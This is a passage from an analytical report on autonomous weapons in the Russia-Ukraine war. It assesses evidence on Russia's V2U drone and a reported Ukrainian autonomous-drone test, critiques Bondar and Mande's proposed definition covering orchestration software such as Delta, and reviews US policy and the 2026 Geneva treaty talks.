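The evidence makes it likely, but not certain, that the V2U finds its own targets. The missing modem, the processor and the reported detection program fit this explanation better than they fit a drone that flies to a fixed point. But the best hardware evidence comes from the autumn of 2025, while the most striking behaviour comes from the previous spring, when a pilot could still have been involved. Footage of a V2U from the later batch hitting a vehicle that had moved after the drone's launch would be much stronger evidence.

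Euromaidan Press interviewed more than a dozen developers, military insiders and analysts for an early 2026 article on killer robots, and concluded that fully autonomous weapons did not exist yet. Stepanenko told the outlet that Russian operators still had to determine the target and that automatic decision-making was "still missing". Her description fits most of the Russian drones in Bondar's report, but no operator could have chosen a target in flight for a V2U that had no communication link. One of the outlet's own interviewees, a drone developer for Ukraine's National Guard who goes by Walrus, said both sides already had the capability but did not use it widely.

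If Russia has removed the operator from the V2U, error rates alone cannot explain why Ukraine still requires human approval. Russian software presumably makes mistakes too, and Bondar told Nover that Ukraine was ahead in software. The number of mistakes each army will accept must also matter. In the June 2026 brief, Bondar and Mande say that Russia is free of the "ethical or regulatory limits" that bind the West. That gives ethics a larger role than Bondar gave it when she explained Ukraine's choice to Nover.

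### The Ukrainian test of 2024

Ukraine may have tried something similar before the V2U reached the front. In June 2026, New Scientist reported Kokhanovskyy's account of a test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024. Ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres to a chosen section of the front and switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which they searched for and attacked targets. Glavnoe's *No operator and no communication* reports him as saying that the crew had no link to the drones and received no video from them. Piloted drones later checked the results, and Kokhanovskyy said that the quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers and one truck".

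Kokhanovskyy, who made the test public, wasn't there. He said a Ukrainian military unit had carried it out, so his account was secondhand. The inspection could confirm bodies and a damaged truck, but on an active front it would not necessarily show which weapon had hit them. Kokhanovskyy also builds autonomous weapons and wants Ukraine to relax its rules on them, which gives him a reason to advertise what they can do. However, he described a small result and said the method had never gone into wider use, which someone promoting the technology would not usually say.

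No one else has publicly confirmed the test. Small Wars Journal initially wrote that a manufacturer had "confirmed" it, but the manufacturer was the source of the claim, and the many later articles all go back to his account. In August 2026, Small Wars Journal reported that the Ukrainian government had not confirmed the test and was unlikely to. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) contains the nearest thing to an official response, a Ukrainian commander's statement that his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems and that people always make the key decisions. He was describing his own unit's practice, so his statement neither confirms nor rules out a test by another unit two years earlier.

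Bondar does not appear to have commented publicly on the test, and the June 2026 brief does not mention it. If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, the drones met the American directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, but a single trial with ten drones does not amount to fielding such a weapon.

The test even fits her explanation fairly well. The developers did not need software that could reliably tell a Russian from a Ukrainian if the unit sent the drones where it expected to find only Russians. People still made the decision that protected their own side, but they chose an area instead of a particular target. That protection fails if a Ukrainian patrol or a civilian enters the area after launch. The result was also unimpressive, since the ten drones hit only two soldiers and a truck. One academic quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian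 soldiers* concluded that the test must have shown that keeping people in the loop was militarily more effective.

Reports differ on what Ukrainian rules forbid. Bondar told Nover in March 2025 that no law or regulation limited military AI, but accounts from 2026 describe a ban. Small Wars Journal first said the ban covered fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, then said in August that it covered any use of AI in the final stage of interception. Taken literally, the second version would outlaw the last-mile navigation that Ukrainian forces openly buy, so the first is more plausible. The ban may be newer than Bondar's interview, or it may be a military policy without the force of law. It also may not last. Tom's Hardware reports that officials at the press event where Kokhanovskyy spoke said the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies.

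### What Bondar means by "fully autonomous"

Bondar's position changed between 2025 and 2026, and new evidence is enough to explain most of the change. In March 2025 she wrote that autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield. The V2U drone had been in combat for about a month by then, but Ukrainian intelligence did not publish its findings on it until June. The versions without modems turned up that autumn. In April 2026 she opened her report on Russia by describing "the emergence of fully autonomous weapons systems" in the war.

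Bondar and Mande's June 2026 brief seems to contradict itself. They write that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", where "edge" means aboard the drone. In the next sentence they say that Russia has come closest with "its fully autonomous V2U drone". Later they write that "Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine".

The statements are compatible if "end-to-end" autonomy is the stricter standard. In the brief, a drone with genuine autonomy receives only a goal and works out the rest, including its route. A V2U that follows a route planned by people and attacks whatever its software recognises would fall short of that standard, but it would still meet the directive's definition because nobody intervenes after launch. Bondar made a similar distinction in April, when she wrote that Russia had achieved "functional independence at the tactical edge" but not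 comprehensive autonomy. The brief never explains the distinction, and the May 2025 incident makes it less clear. If the seven drones did abandon their mission and organise their own attack, they were doing some of the planning that end-to-end autonomy requires.

In April, Bondar wrote that Russia had "likely" used a fully autonomous weapon, an inference about one type of drone, the V2U. In June, she and Mande stated as fact that Russia had used such "systems," in the plural, without offering new evidence on the V2U. Different definitions cannot explain why they dropped "likely." The unqualified sentence appears where they urge the United States to start experimenting with autonomy immediately, and a Russian lead supports that urgency better if it is certain than if it is only probable. The April wording is closer to what the evidence supports.

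## How Bondar would define and govern autonomous weapons

Bondar and Mande's sentence about Russia is part of a larger argument about what counts as an autonomous weapon. Their June 2026 CSIS brief starts from the American directive's test, which is whether a system can select and engage targets without further human intervention. They say that in practice people apply this test to the "effector", the drone or missile that delivers the explosive, and overlook the software that commands it. A program that combines sensor data, assigns targets and determines when to strike, all without an operator, meets the test even though it has no warhead of its own.

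They would therefore define an autonomous weapon system as any agent that, after someone switches it on, is "capable of selecting and engaging targets" without further human input. The agent could be inside a munition or be software that commands one. They don't define "agent", but their examples include both machines and programs. The directive regulates autonomous weapons but does not ban them, so a wider definition would mean more testing and review.

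### Delta

Their main example of such orchestration software is Delta, the Ukrainian army's shared digital map. Volunteers began it in 2016 to help soldiers in the Donbas see what was in front of them, and it grew one application at a time. According to the CSIS brief, it now keeps drones out of each other's way, helps units tell friend from foe, streams live video with AI analysis and carries secure messages. Its data come from drones, commercial satellites, microphones, jamming sensors, allied intelligence and civilians who report sightings through chatbots. Bondar and Mande think Ukraine could not manage its roughly 400 types of drones without a common system. Russia is building an equivalent called Svod.

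None of these functions amounts to choosing a target and attacking it. Bondar and Mande write that orchestration software can select and engage "in exactly the sense the directive names". They then write that it will "soon" do so without an operator in the loop. But the directive's definition already requires that no operator intervene, so by their own description Delta does not yet meet it.

Small Wars Journal's *The drone is not the weapon. The software commanding it is* (2026), a summary of the brief, misses this point and describes the software as "already selecting and engaging". It also attributes 80 percent of strike missions to "software-driven drones", but Bondar and Mande's figure covers all drones, and pilots fly most of them.

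### Four cases

An FPV drone that a pilot has locked onto a truck is not an autonomous weapon under either the current definition or the proposed one, because the pilot selected the target. This is true even if jamming prevents the pilot from calling off the attack. The classification is doubtful only when the software moves the pilot's mark to a different object.

The V2U meets both definitions if it finds its own targets, as the evidence suggests. The proposal does not change this, because the software that selects the target is aboard the drone.

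Delta with human commanders falls outside both. It may influence which target a commander notices first, but a person decides on the strike.

The proposal matters most for a future version of Delta that assigns strikes itself. Suppose Delta detects a truck, chooses to attack it and sends the coordinates to a drone, which flies there and explodes. No person chose the truck, but an official who examined the drone and the software separately would not find an autonomous weapon, because the drone only flies to a given point, much as a guided missile does, and the software has no weapon of its own. The best reason to adopt Bondar and Mande's definition is that it covers this case.

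The current wording may also close the gap, because a "weapon system" can include both the drone and the software that directs it. In that case the Pentagon needs to clarify its definition rather than replace it. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours updating the existing definitions. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the policy's last revision, said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that its drafters meant it to adapt to new technology. The choice between clarifying and replacing the definition matters little in practice if the officials who decide which projects need a review all read the text the same way, but Bondar and Mande say they don't.

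The future Delta might instead send its assignment to a human pilot, who flies the drone and can refuse. The software would then select targets but could not engage them by itself, so even the new definition probably would not cover it. A pilot who receives a new target every minute may have little basis for refusing any of them, so the definition could leave out a system in which software makes most of the real choices.

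### "Capable of" and "can lead to a kill"

An army could also run the future Delta with a setting that requires a commander to approve every strike. The software would still be "capable of" attacking without intervention if the phrase refers to the code, but not if it refers to the system as configured. The word "can" in the current directive is ambiguous in the same way.

There is a good argument for basing the rules on the code, because a commander could switch off the approval setting in seconds, perhaps during an attack, when it is too late to test anything. But if the rules treated software the same whether approval was on or off, they would give the military no reason to keep it on. One solution would be to test the software in both settings before anyone uses it, and to require a named commander to authorise removing the approval step. Bondar and Mande do not discuss this problem.

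Bondar and Mande also describe the scope of their proposal much more broadly, writing in the CSIS brief that it would cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". This phrase leaves out both the selection of targets and the absence of a human. It would cover both today's Delta and the FPV drone that a pilot has locked onto a truck. Arguably, it would even cover the Zvook microphone network, since its alerts help crews shoot down incoming drones. Bondar and Mande present the phrase as a consequence of their definition, but it doesn't follow from it.

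It is probably a loose summary. If the Pentagon copied it into the directive, however, reviewers would have to examine a large share of all military software and would have less time for the systems that attack unaided. Skilled reviewers are already scarce. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports that the office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026.

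### What they want the US military to do

Bondar and Mande want the United States to build one orchestration system that works with any approved drone, regardless of which company made it or which service bought it. In March 2026 the Pentagon chose the Maven Smart System, a targeting and intelligence program, as the backbone for connecting its forces, but the army, navy and air force are each still building their own software. Bondar and Mande advise the military to use the common system in training from the start, so that tactics develop along with the software.

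They say the government should own this software, as it owns the nuclear arsenal, while private companies develop it. That would protect the military if a chief executive changed their mind or an ally refused a particular company's product.

Government ownership would also remove an outside check. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon took coercive action against it in February and March 2026. An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how an army fights, but if suppliers can no longer set limits, more depends on the military's own checks.

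The main check Bondar and Mande propose is evaluation. They want the military to define and measure good performance before deployment, then analyse missions, assess risks and learn where the software fails while gradually expanding autonomy. The Pentagon's record gives some reason to doubt that it would do this. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers a congressional watchdog's finding that military AI projects do not always closely follow the department's guidelines. Liang adds that the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds. Bondar and Mande could fairly answer that this is a reason to build up evaluation now, but their plan to expand autonomy is much riskier without it.

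They also expect people to move away from the fighting, first to remote-control stations and "eventually onto the loop rather than in it". They support this with the rescue of a two-person F-15E crew that Iran shot down in April 2026, which took 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel. The example strongly supports taking people out of aircraft, but not out of the decision to strike, because a remote pilot is already out of the aircraft. The case for moving people onto the loop depends on their other claim, that people cannot keep up with the amount of data and the speed of decisions. That move is also bigger than the wording suggests, since a system that attacks by itself while a person watches meets the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon.

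Bondar and Mande recommended giving the programme to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon body for which the department had requested about $54 billion for 2027. This advice is now partly out of date, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials want the command to begin operating by October 2027. The mission statement she quotes is about building large numbers of affordable unmanned systems and does not mention common software. That is close to the emphasis on buying drones that Bondar and Mande criticised.

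### The argument about falling behind Russia

In the CSIS brief, Bondar and Mande argue for starting immediately because Russia is learning from every engagement in Ukraine and the United States "cannot match that learning rate by deliberating". They propose experiments in American training and exercises, where the military controls the conditions, rather than sending untested weapons into combat.

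They are right that waiting has a drawback, although it is less certain than they suggest, because the evidence that Russia has fielded such weapons is an inference about the V2U. Exercises also seem unlikely to close the gap. A Russian jamming crew changes its methods because its survival depends on doing so, and no exercise fully reproduces that pressure. If Russia learns quickly because it is in combat, an American programme confined to exercises would still fall behind, and the same reasoning would then favour using autonomous weapons in a war.

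Critics worry that this logic speeds up a race. If each army treats the other's progress as a reason to hurry, both may accept weaker human control than either wanted. McAuliffe's 2026 article on Ukraine described such a "lethal race". Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, told NOTUS that taking people out of the kill chain makes it easier to kill and so easier to go to war. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, was closer to Bondar and Mande's view and said that any policy had to consider what adversaries were doing.

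Bondar and Mande compare orchestration software with the first nuclear weapon, which they say gave its owner a strategic advantage "for a generation". But the Soviet Union tested its own bomb only four years after the United States did. Bondar and Mande also say that Russia is already building Svod, having seen what Delta does for Ukraine. If a rival can copy the software within a few years, the lead it gives is a much weaker reason to take risks with human control.

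The race objection is weaker against experiments than against fielding. Testing can slow a race by showing that a system is not fit for use, but only if the military is willing to stop a programme after a bad result. Bondar and Mande do not say how bad a result would have to be for the military to stop a programme.

### The overdue revision of the directive

President Donald Trump created an opening for their definition on 5 June 2026, when he signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. No revised text seems to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued an update without publishing it, so outsiders can't yet tell whether it changed the definition.

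Bondar and Mande read the White House memorandum as support for their proposal, since it treats AI as a layered "technology stack" and requires AI systems to be controllable. The first point is weak, because the memorandum uses the term "stack" in connection with security and foreign technology, not to define a weapon. The second is better, but it counts against their warning that a definition limited to drones would leave orchestration software outside the memorandum's system of assurance. The memorandum requires "all AI technologies adopted" to be reliable and controllable, which covers Delta-like software whether or not the directive calls it a weapon. Under a drone-only definition, such software would still miss the directive's own review for autonomous weapons.

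In the memorandum, controllability means the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". This fits having a person on the loop and doesn't require anyone to approve an attack beforehand.

A Defense Department official told NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop". This is misleading if it means that a person must approve each attack. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which Liang notes has lacked a clear definition. It also provides a review process for weapons that attack without further human intervention, which implies that it allows them.

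Congress may settle some of this. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require operators to be able to supervise such systems and to intervene or shut them down. The military would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind each selection of a target, and to track failures and near misses. These rules would strengthen human control more than a new definition alone, because they specify what operators must be able to do. Liang reported that the House version left more to the Pentagon and that the Senate text might not become law.

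### The UN talks

Governments have tried to write international rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon and has 128 member states. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that, before the members' review conference in Geneva in November 2026, a committee chair proposed negotiations on a binding protocol, with a draft to be ready by 2028. By the middle of the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

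The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate them. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Løvold, who writes for a group that supports a treaty, says that at around 2 a.m. on the last night the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words, and by 3:30 the prohibitions had gone and "negotiate" had become "elaborate". According to the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026), states agreed to elaborate a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) quotes the Swiss foreign ministry calling the mandate "a significant step forward".

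Russia led the opposition to a mandate for binding rules, and the United States also opposed one. Diplomats said the American delegates were looking for a compromise while Russia was filibustering, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Guardian. The United States largely prefers to let each state apply existing humanitarian law through its own controls, as Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026) noted before the conference.

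In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states during the conference to act immediately to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. A week earlier, in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch had warned that inaction would leave civilians dangerously exposed.

Ukraine's position is harder to establish. Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's reporting places Ukraine among European and NATO states that expressed support for, or openness to, a new protocol, though not necessarily a binding one. The same summary says France and Germany resisted binding law, although both had joined an October call for a strict negotiating mandate.

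In earlier work, Bondar criticised Ukraine's government for promising to follow international rules on military AI that do not yet exist, while leaving developers free to build what they like. The Geneva outcome makes her criticism more pressing, because the promise will probably have no specific content before 2028. Developers and commanders are still subject to the existing rules of war, which forbid attacks on civilians but do not specify how reliable recognition software must be or when a person must approve a strike. Some 2026 reports mention a Ukrainian ban on fully autonomous targeting, which would fill part of this gap if it is binding.

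It is unclear whether Bondar supports a treaty. She and Mande do not mention one in the CSIS brief, but the brief is about American policy, so the omission is little evidence of her view, and she may have addressed the question elsewhere. Supporters of a ban could use her definition to cover software as well as drones, but the definition would then have an effect she has not proposed. Classifying Delta-like software as an autonomous weapon would require a review under the directive, but could make the software illegal under a ban.
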